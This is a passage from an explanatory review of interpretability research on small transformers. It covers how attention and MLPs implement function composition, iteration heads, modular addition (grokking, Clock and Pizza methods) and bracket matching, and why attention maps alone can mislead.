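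Ramesh and colleagues suspect that deeper models spread the functions over the MLPs of several layers. Heads in each layer would then check whether the prompt names a function stored there and, if so, pass the data through it. Models that sort numbers show evidence of such spreading, but Ramesh and colleagues didn't test for it in their own models, so it is unclear how closely the 12-layer model resembles the one-layer one.

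Some researchers summarise the attention maps of a deep model with statistics instead of training a smaller one. Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, trained models on sequences generated by repeatedly applying a grammar's rules, and measured how much each layer's attention depends on where tokens sit in the grammar's tree. On one test of generalisation, this score was highest in the first layer of GPT-style models and in the last layer of BERT-style models (0.51 in both). Liu suggests that this specialisation may be necessary for compositional reasoning, but the only evidence is that the scores changed during training at about the same time as the models' abilities.

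A one-layer model can't replace a deep one for direct answers. Transformers needed at least two or three layers even to compose one permutation with one bijection. In the step-by-step format, the model runs again for every symbol it writes and gets each result back as input, but in the direct format it has to apply every function in one pass. To apply F and then G, it needs G in a later layer than F. To also be able to apply G and then F, it needs another copy of F after G. Ramesh and colleagues' hand-built model for direct answers has one layer per function.

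They conjecture that a model of reasonable width can't do much better than this, so the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of functions. This seems doubtful, because transformers can double the number of lookups with each layer, and a similar trick should work here. One layer could combine neighbouring functions into pairs, each stored as a single table for the ten symbols, and the next layer could combine the pairs into groups of four. The number of layers would then grow only with the logarithm of the number of functions.

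The 12-layer models had more than enough layers for five functions and still failed, so depth isn't the only obstacle. Ramesh and colleagues estimate that direct training needs about five times as many compositions as step-by-step training in this case, because the model has to learn each function again for every layer where it might need it. That would be a few hundred compositions, but 2,000 weren't enough. The researchers think training tends to find weights that memorise compositions, even though weights that generalise exist.

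### Iteration heads

The step-by-step task needs only one layer because its layout never changes. *Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks where the input length varies. The model reads up to 32 symbols and an end marker, then writes the running result for each symbol in turn. In the parity task, the running result is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even, so the input "1 0 1 1" gives "1 1 0 1". At each step, the model needs the previous result, which is at its current position, and the next input symbol. How far back that symbol is depends on the input length, so the head can't look a fixed number of places back.

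Two layers can solve this. In the example, the input takes up positions 1 to 4, the end marker is at position 5, and the model has written two results at positions 6 and 7. To write the third result, it does the following:

1. The first-layer head at position 7 attends to the end marker and copies its position, 5.
2. The first MLP works out which input symbol comes next: 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
3. The second-layer head attends to position 3 and copies the symbol there, a 1.
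4. The second MLP combines this 1 with the previous result, also a 1, and the model writes 0.

Cabannes and colleagues call this mechanism an iteration head. It appeared in their trained models, which had two layers with one head each. In the first layer's map, every position after the input attends to the end marker, which makes a vertical line. In the second layer's map, attention moves along the input one symbol at a time, which makes a diagonal.

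Their evidence is stronger than that for the one-layer model of function composition. They measured negligible variation in the maps across inputs of the same length. When they removed all attention except the vertical line and the diagonal, accuracy stayed perfect. When they removed the attention to the end marker or to the next symbol, accuracy fell nearly to chance.

They also tested whether attention and the MLP do separate jobs. They took a model that had learned to copy its input and retrained only its second MLP on parity. It reached 100% in fewer than 20 passes through the data. In this case, the attention layers fetch the symbols and the MLP determines what happens to them. In other cases the split was less clean, because the second head's output-value part and the final readout also helped compute the result.

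When the vectors were small, some models had trouble calculating the position and used a shortcut instead of this mechanism. The first layer copied each input symbol to the position after it, so that every second position held two symbols, and the second head attended only to those positions. The head seems to skip half the input on its attention map, but it uses all of it.

One-layer models also learned to write out correct steps for parity, using a circuit that Cabannes and colleagues describe as fundamentally different from an iteration head. So a one-layer model that writes out the same steps as a deeper one may compute them differently.

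### Fetching numbers for an addition

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) tested in more detail how attention and the MLP divide a computation between them. Their model reads assignments such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42" and then a sum such as "b + 19", which it must work out modulo 59 (numbers start again from 0 after 58). Here the answer is 36. The model has two attention layers with one head each, and a single MLP after the second.

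In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable before it, and the final "=" attends to the two terms of the sum. In the second layer, the "=" attends to the numbers to be added. For a variable such as b, it attends to the number that received the label "b" in the first layer, much as an induction head finds a match. It attends directly to any term that is already a number.

If this reading of the maps is right, the MLP should receive only the two numbers, whether or not they came from variables. Exoo and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they compared the vector that enters the MLP with the sum of what the second head would copy from the two numbers, and found that the two vectors pointed in almost the same direction. Second, they left out the attention patterns, fed that sum straight into the MLP, and read off the answer for all 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers.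 The answer was correct for 99.94% of the pairs, or all but about two, so the MLP can do the addition by itself once it has the right numbers.

The model also generalised. Exoo and colleagues left about 30% of the number pairs out of training in every form, and the model got 99.4% of those right. They also kept certain variables out of one of the two places in the sum during training, and the model got 99.6% right when those variables appeared there. Ramesh and colleagues' models failed a similar test, perhaps because the training data differed. Most of Exoo and colleagues' variables appeared in both places, which encourages the model to treat the places alike, whereas in-order compositions tie every function except the identity to one place.

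The model generalised to new places late in training. Up to about step 14,500, it always failed when b was the second term. The attention patterns show where it went wrong. In the first layer, the "=" attended less to b than to other variables, and in the second layer it then missed b's value. Over the next 1,500 steps, the attention scores for b and the accuracy both rose. Exoo and colleagues didn't raise these scores by hand to see whether that alone would fix the errors. In a second training run, the same kind of delay occurred when a different variable, k, was the first term.

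## Modular addition: from memorising to generalising in one layer

In the model that Exoo and colleagues studied, the MLP can add two numbers modulo 59 once attention has fetched them. Their analysis of that step builds on earlier work with networks that only do modular addition. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of such a network, a one-layer transformer whose attention weights are part of the arithmetic.

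### A late jump in accuracy

Addition modulo P is like counting around a clock face numbered from 0 to P − 1, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. A network can learn such sums by memorising a table or by finding a general method.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tasks of this kind. They found that accuracy on unseen examples can jump from chance to perfect long after a network has memorised its training examples, and they called this grokking.

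Nanda and colleagues used P = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs of numbers, and trained on 30% of them. The model has four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. Its input is "a b =", and it gives its answer at the "=". Training used weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights. The model had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around pass 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

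Grokking needs an intermediate amount of training data. When trained on 60% of the pairs or more, the model generalised at once, and with 20% or less it hadn't generalised after 40,000 passes. It also never generalised without weight decay or some other pressure against memorising. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, so the delay isn't limited to arithmetic. They also eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks.

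### Adding with waves

The trained model places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, neighbouring numbers are an angle w = 2πk/P apart, so counting from 0 to P goes round k times and ends where it began. This takes care of the "modulo". The method has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
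2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
3. The readout gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. The readout adds up the scores from all the circles.

Consider 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1. The angle between neighbouring numbers is 51.4°, so 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give a cosine of 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and a sine of 0.88 + 0.10 = 0.97, up to rounding. This is the point at 102.9°, the position of 2. The table shows the scores for all seven candidates, with a second circle added.

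| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one circle, 2 already scores highest, but its neighbours score nearly as high. Adding the second circle, which has different runners-up, increases the lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Combining circles matters more with 113 numbers. On the circle with k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but on the circle with k = 35 it scores −0.990. The model that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

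### What the attention weights do

Step 2 multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b. The embedding and the readout are linear and can't do this, but an attention head can, because it multiplies each value by an attention weight.

At the "=", each head gives less than half a percent of its attention to the "=" itself, so the weights on a and b add up to almost exactly 1. The weight on a closely follows

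A = 0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

with a single frequency for each head. This formula explains 98 to 99% of the variation in the weights. To see what it achieves, set β to zero and suppose the head copies the sine of each number. Its output is then

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

The first part is a plain average. Multiplying out the second part gives −sin(w(a + b)), which the method needs, and two leftover terms that each depend on only one of the numbers.

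Two of the four heads work roughly like this, one for frequency 35 and one for 52. The other two both have frequency 42 but opposite patterns, so when one attends to a, the other attends to b. Since they copy nearly the same information, the patterns cancel, and together they just pass on both embeddings. Nanda and colleagues suspect the model needs this boost because weight decay keeps the embeddings small. The MLP therefore has to do the multiplying for frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

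A single attention map reveals almost none of this. The formula for the frequency-52 head puts 0.93 of the attention on the 0 for 0 + 5, but only 0.59 for 0 + 4. A reader who saw only the first map might conclude that the head ignores the 5. The wave appears only in a plot of the weight for all 12,769 pairs. Even this plot can mislead, because the two frequency-42 heads have patterns as regular as the others, and only the output-value parts show that these patterns have no net effect.

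### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the model with the waves that their account predicts. The table gives the loss after each change. Guessing evenly among the 113 possible answers would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Make the attention weights a linear function of the scores | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted waves | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
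| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP that carry the five sines and cosines | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The model still works without nearly everything the explanation leaves out, and performs slightly better without some of it, but removing the ten directions makes it worse than guessing. The explanation is about as faithful as any in this field. It also covers generalisation unusually well, because the task has only 12,769 possible inputs and the researchers could check them all. It is weakest for the MLP, where the fitted waves describe what the neurons compute but not how neurons that only cut off negative values produce multiplication, and 79 neurons fit the waves too poorly to be replaced by them.

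### Watching the method form

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back and measure how far the method had developed at each point in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the logits. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the model comes to depend on them.

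| Passes through the data | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the first phase, the model memorises the training pairs. In the second, the wave method gradually takes over on those pairs, but accuracy on new pairs hardly changes because the memorised part still adds noise to the model's answers there. Accuracy on new pairs jumps in the third phase, when weight decay removes the memorised part, which the model no longer needs. The general method is therefore largely in place thousands of passes before test accuracy jumps.

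Nobody could have used these measures to predict the jump. As Barez and colleagues note, researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Here the frequencies differ from run to run, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that in simpler networks without attention, the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network uses. Nanda and colleagues also tried a version that checks all 56 possible frequencies and takes the largest effect. It gave similar curves, but it still requires knowing that the model will use waves, and it doesn't predict when the jump will come.

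### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether a network has to add this way. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 and blended the learned attention weights with constant ones:

new weights = r × learned weights + (1 − r) × 1

At r = 1 this is ordinary attention. At r = 0 the attention map is the same for every pair of numbers, and the models still learned to get every sum right.

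They call the method described above the Clock. With constant attention, the head can only add the two points on the circle, which gives a point in the direction of their midpoint. Zhong and colleagues found that the model then uses a method they call the Pizza. The midpoint of a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Its direction encodes half the sum. To double the angle, the MLP needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The method's name comes from the slices into which the possible answers divide the disc. The two methods give a candidate c these scores:

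Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza less reliable for some pairs of numbers. In the modulo 7 example, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2. With k = 1, the factor is 0.90 for the first pair but only 0.22 for the second, because 6 and 3 lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre. Other circles put different pairs opposite each other, so using several makes up for this. A Pizza model got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in its embeddings and 91.4% with three, while a Clock model with three got 100%.

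The difference also shows in the outputs. In the model with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits for a single circle, while the Clock formula explained 75%. Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the correct answer's logit depends on the distance between a and b, on a scale from 0 (it depends only on the distance) to 1 (it doesn't depend on the distance). The Pizza model scored 0.17 and the Clock model 0.85.

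As r increased, models switched from the Pizza to the Clock fairly abruptly, and wider models switched later. After several attempts, the researchers even got a very wide model with ordinary attention to learn the Pizza. So we can't tell which method a model uses just because it answers correctly or has learned attention. Models that sort numbers can also differ in the algorithms they use.

### One method or two

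*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) disputes that these are separate algorithms. It compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one in every group. In the table for 5 + 4, the first circle gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, the second gives them to 2, 5 and 6, and only 2 is in both groups.

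On this view, the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of P. Their theorem implies that for P = 113, if each circle contributes at most 1, four randomly chosen frequencies give the right answer a lead of more than 0.4 at least half the time. The models in Nanda and colleagues' five runs with their main setup used three to five frequencies.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. They trained 703 models of each type and examined the inputs to the MLP's neurons. Learned and constant attention gave nearly the same result, the disc of midpoints that Zhong and colleagues had associated with the Pizza. The disc even appeared in the Clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published.

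That seems too strong. The disc describes the input to the neurons, but Zhong and colleagues measured the output, where the models did differ. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the two heads that multiply waves in the model of Nanda and colleagues, unless their products are small compared with the plain sums that reach the MLP. But that model leaves three of its five frequencies for the MLP to multiply, so attention does only part of the multiplication. The evidence fits a common strategy of combining several circles, with the work divided differently between attention and the MLP.

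### Models with more layers

Nanda and colleagues trained five two-layer models. These also used three to five frequencies, and sums of waves explained 84 to 92% of the variation in their logits, compared with 95% in the main one-layer model.

Zhong and colleagues found clear circles in the embeddings of 34% of their one-layer transformers, but in only 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers didn't work out how those models add. They counted a model as having clear circles only if the four main directions of its embedding were almost pure waves, so some of the rejected models may still use waves.

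McCracken and colleagues tested models with up to four layers by replacing neurons with fitted waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% in most training settings they tried. In the deeper transformers, simple waves in a and b were enough for the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in a + b. The strategy thus seems to still work with extra layers, though the layer where the model combines the two numbers can change.

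It may also extend beyond addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) applies the analysis to modular multiplication, which logarithms turn into addition.

### Addition in large language models

Language models also encode numbers with waves, but mostly with periods suited to decimal digits. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes each number as a point on a helix, which combines waves of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line for size. The wave with period 10 encodes the last digit, so adding angles on its circle gives the last digit of a sum. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study of GPT-2-XL and other models. In that study, attention layers used waves with short periods for the modular part of addition, and MLPs used waves with long periods to approximate the size of the answer.

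The waves alone are weak evidence of a method. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. A recurrent network had a stronger period-10 signal than a transformer trained on the same data, yet a linear classifier couldn't read the last digit from the recurrent network's embeddings. On the transformer's embeddings, the classifier scored 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Fu, Zhou and colleagues include Nanda and colleagues among those who inferred too much from such signals, but the ablations in Nanda's study are separate evidence without this problem.

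*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months with ordinary addition, even though it represents months on a circle, which would seem to suit the Clock. Asked which month comes six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only then converts 14 to February. When the researchers moved the relevant part of the internal state from such a question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model output the predicted sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases. This figure includes answers that were exactly 100 too large. The model never output a month. The same method explains some errors. When the model got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had still computed the correct sum in 63% of the interventions.

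In this model, attention has moved the number of months to the last position by layer 15, and the MLP in layer 18 does the addition. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP, in groups that each handle one period. Changing the waves changed the answer in the expected direction, but only after the researchers made the waves ten times stronger, so the model probably also uses other information.

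A different account describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), individual neurons respond to patterns such as a result within a certain range, two equal numbers or a particular remainder, and their combined effect produces the answer. The two accounts overlap, since a neuron that responds to a remainder is also periodic, but they differ on whether the neurons carry out one general procedure. Other work cited in *Close enough?* finds separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, and researchers have also traced two-digit addition in a model retrained to use sparse attention.

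Adding longer numbers is a harder test, and it can't be applied to the one-layer model because its task has only 113 numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026) examined Llama-3.2-1B after extra training on arithmetic. A probe could recover the last digit of each input from the model's internal vectors, but could barely recover the last digit of their sum. Improving this representation didn't stop accuracy from collapsing on numbers with more digits than those in training.

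## Matching brackets: different attention maps, same answers

Trained networks can match brackets in more than one way, as they can with addition. Researchers had a clear idea of what the attention map for bracket matching should look like, so they could check whether trained models have it. In the main study of this question, most models got nearly every bracket right without that map.

### Bracket languages

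A bracket language, also called a Dyck language, contains every correctly nested string of brackets. With two types of bracket, "[()]" belongs to the language and "([)]" doesn't. The depth at a position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In a language of bounded depth, the depth never exceeds a fixed limit. The limit takes away little realism, because human language rarely nests more than a few levels deep.

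A model learns such a language by predicting the next bracket. The next bracket can usually open a new pair of any type, but it can close only the last unmatched opening bracket. After "([][]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". In the natural attention map for this task, each closing bracket attends to the last opening bracket that is still unmatched, because that bracket determines what can close next.

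Yao and colleagues showed in 2021 that two layers are enough to produce this map. The first layer averages all the brackets so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. Its MLP then converts the average into the depth. The second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket at the same depth as the current position.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
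| Bracket | ( | [ | ] | [ | ] |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

At position 5 the depth is 1, and the most recent opening bracket with depth 1 is the "(" at position 1. Ebrahimi and colleagues reported maps of this kind in trained transformers in 2020.

### Models without the expected map

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, tested how often ordinary training leads to this map. They trained two-layer models, with one head per layer, on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and a maximum nesting depth of four. Every model predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but few of the second-layer maps looked as expected. The maps also changed with the random starting weights, the learning rate and the way the model encoded positions.

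To measure this variation, Wen and colleagues trained models from 40 random starts and compared their maps for the string "]](((())))". They summed the squared differences between corresponding cells. This sum averaged 2.20 for models with position encodings and 2.27 for models without them, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated maps.

These scores are hard to interpret. Random maps spread their attention over many tokens, so they are far from the most different maps possible. Two rows that put all their weight on different tokens differ by 2, so one such pair could account for most of a score. The scores show that the models didn't all learn the same map, but the plots are better evidence that few learned the expected one.

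Another test used strings of 19 brackets to compare the layers of models with an extra residual connection. Random attention maps differed by 3.33, where the largest possible difference is a little under 40.

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 0.05 | 7.7 | – |
| Three layers | 0.07 | 5.1 | 24.1 |

First-layer attention maps barely varied, and in the three-layer models they were close to uniform, which is consistent with the layer counting bracket depth. Later-layer maps differed from model to model more than random maps do.

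### Why so many maps work

Wen and colleagues also trained models that had to spread their attention evenly over all visible positions. These models were over 99% accurate, although their attention maps were the same for all strings of a given length.

The value vectors make this possible. Suppose each combination of bracket type and depth has its own direction, and an opening bracket adds +1 in that direction while its partner adds −1. In "([][]", the square brackets cancel and only the "(" remains. Averaging over the five brackets and a start token leaves 1/6 in the direction for "(" at depth 1. Layer normalisation then rescales the vector to a fixed length, so the result is the same however many matched pairs the string contains. After "([()", two directions remain, one for "(" at depth 1 and one for "[" at depth 2. The MLP can use the current depth, 2, to identify "[" as the bracket that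 has to close first.

Uniform attention is one way to meet what Wen and colleagues call the balance condition. Take an opening bracket and its partner, and let s(i, open) and s(i, close) be the attention scores they get from a closing bracket at position i. The condition is that for any two such positions i and m,

s(i, open) − s(i, close) = s(m, open) − s(m, close)

Because of the softmax, this fixes the ratio between the two attention weights. If a "[" gets three times as much attention as its partner at one position, it must get three times as much at every other position. The partner's value vector can then be three times as long and point the opposite way, so the pair cancels everywhere. Many different maps satisfy the condition because it doesn't determine which pair gets the most attention or require an unmatched bracket to stand out.

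The proof that a model needs this balance uses the fact that inserting matched pairs must not change the prediction. Take a string with some brackets still open and insert the same matched pair β times. If each copy adds a vector w to the attention output, the total is v + βw, where v comes from the rest of the string. Layer normalisation rescales this total to a fixed length. If w isn't zero, βw outgrows v as β increases, and the rescaled vector approaches w/‖w‖. This limit contains no information about which brackets are open, so the model can't predict which one to close. A model that is right at every length therefore needs w = 0. The two brackets in a pair must then cancel, whichever closing bracket attends to them, which requires a fixed ratio between their weights.

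The theorem assumes that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth, and that the model predicts optimally at every length. It also assumes that layer normalisation comes right after attention, before the residual connection. The standard GPT arrangement is different, and for it a similar condition is necessary but not sufficient.

A second theorem covers nearly optimal models and shows that the effect of a matched pair must shrink in proportion to the length of the string. But its definition of "nearly optimal" is extremely strict. For the language used in the experiments, the theorem applies only to strings of at least 33 brackets, and at that length the loss would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The theorems show that many different maps can solve the task, but not that any real trained model is balanced.

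They also don't show that training will find many different maps. When Wen and colleagues replaced the first layer with fixed vectors for each bracket's type and depth, as the theorem assumes, the average difference between models fell to 0.24. They suggest this restriction leaves training less room to vary. But the maps still changed with the learning rate and the choice of fixed vectors, and most maps weren't the expected ones. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that their shared map shows how they solve the task.

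The balance condition may be more useful for improving length generalisation. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training, accuracy was much lower than on short strings, and models that violated the condition more tended to do worse. Wen and colleagues then put up to four nested matched pairs in front of a string and added a penalty to the training loss for any change in the model's predictions on that string. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings, though part of the gain may come from seeing longer inputs during training. When they repeated the experiment with strings that could end before every bracket had closed, the penalty still helped, but the size of the violation no longer predicted accuracy.

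### From a map to an algorithm

Jain and Wallace had to construct their alternative attention weights, whereas these different maps came from ordinary training. Each map is accurate for its own model, but it doesn't identify the algorithm. A model with a uniform map could be matching brackets, just counting them, or ignoring the attention layer altogether.

An attention map that looks meaningful can mislead too, even in a one-layer model. Wen and colleagues trained such a model to copy its input, which requires no attention because the residual connection already carries each token to the output. The model was over 90% accurate, and it attended only to closing brackets. Someone who saw only the map could easily think the model was checking where brackets close.

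Looking at a single weight matrix has the same problem. Wen and colleagues prove that a large enough transformer with random weights can closely approximate either of two quite different models, depending on which weights are set to zero. Any one matrix, chosen in advance, can be identical in both pruned transformers.

### Maps that predict behaviour

An attention map may still help predict what a model will do, even if it doesn't show how the model does it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 small transformers that judged whether a string of brackets was valid. The training strings fit two rules. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other accepts only correctly nested strings. All the models were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training. The two rules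 give different answers for strings such as "())(()", which the training data didn't include. Most models either accepted nearly all of these strings or rejected nearly all of them.

None of the one-layer models learned the nesting rule. To detect bad nesting, a model has to find a position where the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones. In the first layer, each position holds only its own bracket, so a head can't identify these positions. In the two- and three-layer models, Li and colleagues found heads after the first layer whose attention separated these positions from the rest. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, so the maps from familiar strings did predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

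Li and colleagues then made all attention uniform to see what these heads contribute. In models with heads that always attended more to the positions where the nesting goes wrong, accuracy on the new strings fell, as one would expect. The more common type of head attended either to those positions or to the others, depending on how the string ended, and accuracy rose in models with this type. These models did follow the nesting rule, as their attention pattern had suggested, but the pattern made them worse at following it. The researchers suspect that these heads are a side effect of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

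On familiar strings, the same ablation reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average, perhaps because counting is enough there and uniform attention can count. The effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of just 0.24, so ablations on familiar strings alone would have revealed little about what the heads do on unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues could make this kind of prediction because they had hundreds of models trained on one task to compare, and they knew in advance which rules to look for. Researchers studying a large language model usually have neither advantage.

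### Simplified attention on new inputs

Researchers often simplify a head's queries and keys before interpreting them, for example by plotting only the directions in which they vary most. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the simplified head still behaves like the original in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer models with one head per layer on a language with 20 types of bracket and depths of up to 10. These models learned the expected map, in which the second layer attends to the last unmatched opening bracket, while most of Wen and colleagues' models did not. The two studies used different languages and somewhat different architectures, and it's unclear which difference matters.

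Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in several ways. In one version, they kept only four of the 32 dimensions of the queries and keys, choosing the directions that explained the most variation over 1,000 training strings. Another version, called one-hot attention, gave all the attention in each row to the token with the highest score. They tested the altered models on strings whose order of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, strings with a new order, and strings with deeper nesting.

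| Test strings | Original model | Four dimensions | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar order | Perfect | Nearly always the same prediction | Close to the original |
| New order | Nearly perfect | Often a different prediction | Close to the original |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% accurate | Often a different prediction | Slightly more accurate than the original |

On familiar strings, the four-dimensional version seems to capture almost everything that matters, but on strings with a new order, it makes the model look worse at generalising than it is. The simplified version's attention often lands an even number of positions away from the right bracket. The strongest directions encode the approximate depth and whether it is odd or even, which is enough for easy strings. For harder ones, the model relies on finer differences in depth, which account for less of the variation. The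 directions also come from training strings, so they can miss whatever the model uses at greater depths. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original did well.

One-hot attention errs in the other direction, making the model look better at deep nesting than it is. In deeply nested strings, the original model sometimes gives the right bracket the most attention but also attends to others, and the mixture leads to a wrong answer. One-hot attention removes the mixture. Reading only the brightest cell in each row would therefore miss the error, which the full row could still explain.

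A test on computer code gave similar results. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. In cases that the original model had got right, the prediction stayed the same more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which weren't in the training data. There was no such gap for more deeply nested Java, possibly because in real code the surrounding text also helps to predict brackets.

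The gap was largest for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. One head stood out on repeated words, and its attention map looks like that of an induction head. With only 16 of its 64 dimensions kept, the prediction stayed the same in 75% of cases on Java but in as few as 61% on an unfamiliar language. The head seems to need the discarded dimensions most when it copies words in unfamiliar code, so a plot of its main directions would understate how widely the copying works.

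### Whether whole circuits avoid the problem

Wen and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out explaining a model by tracing a whole circuit. A circuit analysis also covers the value vectors and the MLPs, so it could explain a model with uniform attention.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, provide an example. They trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves few connections to trace. In one task, the model has to close a list with "]" if it is flat and with "]]" if it is nested. The circuit has only seven nodes and four connections, and works as follows:

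1. A value channel in one head is active at every "[".
2. That head attends almost uniformly, so its output is the average of this value over the text, which indicates how deeply the list is nested.
3. A later head uses this average as its query. In flat lists its attention stays on an attention sink, but in nested lists the query is strong enough to pull attention away, and the head makes "]]" more likely.

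A reader would learn almost nothing from the first head's map, but the circuit shows what the head is for. It also implies that the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Two opening brackets average 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket among 10 tokens gives. Gao and colleagues found that the model does make this mistake. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too. They may also be averaging over brackets, though they could make the same mistake for a different reason.

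This explanation is better tested than most explanations of attention because it predicts a failure on inputs that the analysis hadn't used. However, getting such a small circuit required an unusual model. Sparse models are very inefficient to train, and the researchers also had to remove some redundant parts by hand and rescale others.

Other circuit analyses have held up less well in their details. An informal study tested an explanation of how a tiny transformer checks whether brackets balance. It replaced the model's activations with those from other strings that should be equivalent if the explanation was right. The broad explanation recovered 88 to 93% of the model's performance, but more specific claims recovered only 72%. The loss for those specific claims was 1.22, worse than the 0.573 that comes from giving every string the same probability.

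A circuit analysis can also have the problem that Friedman and colleagues found, because it usually involves simplifying the parts of the circuit. They changed only one component at a time and suggest that simplifying a whole circuit at once might make the mismatch on new inputs worse.

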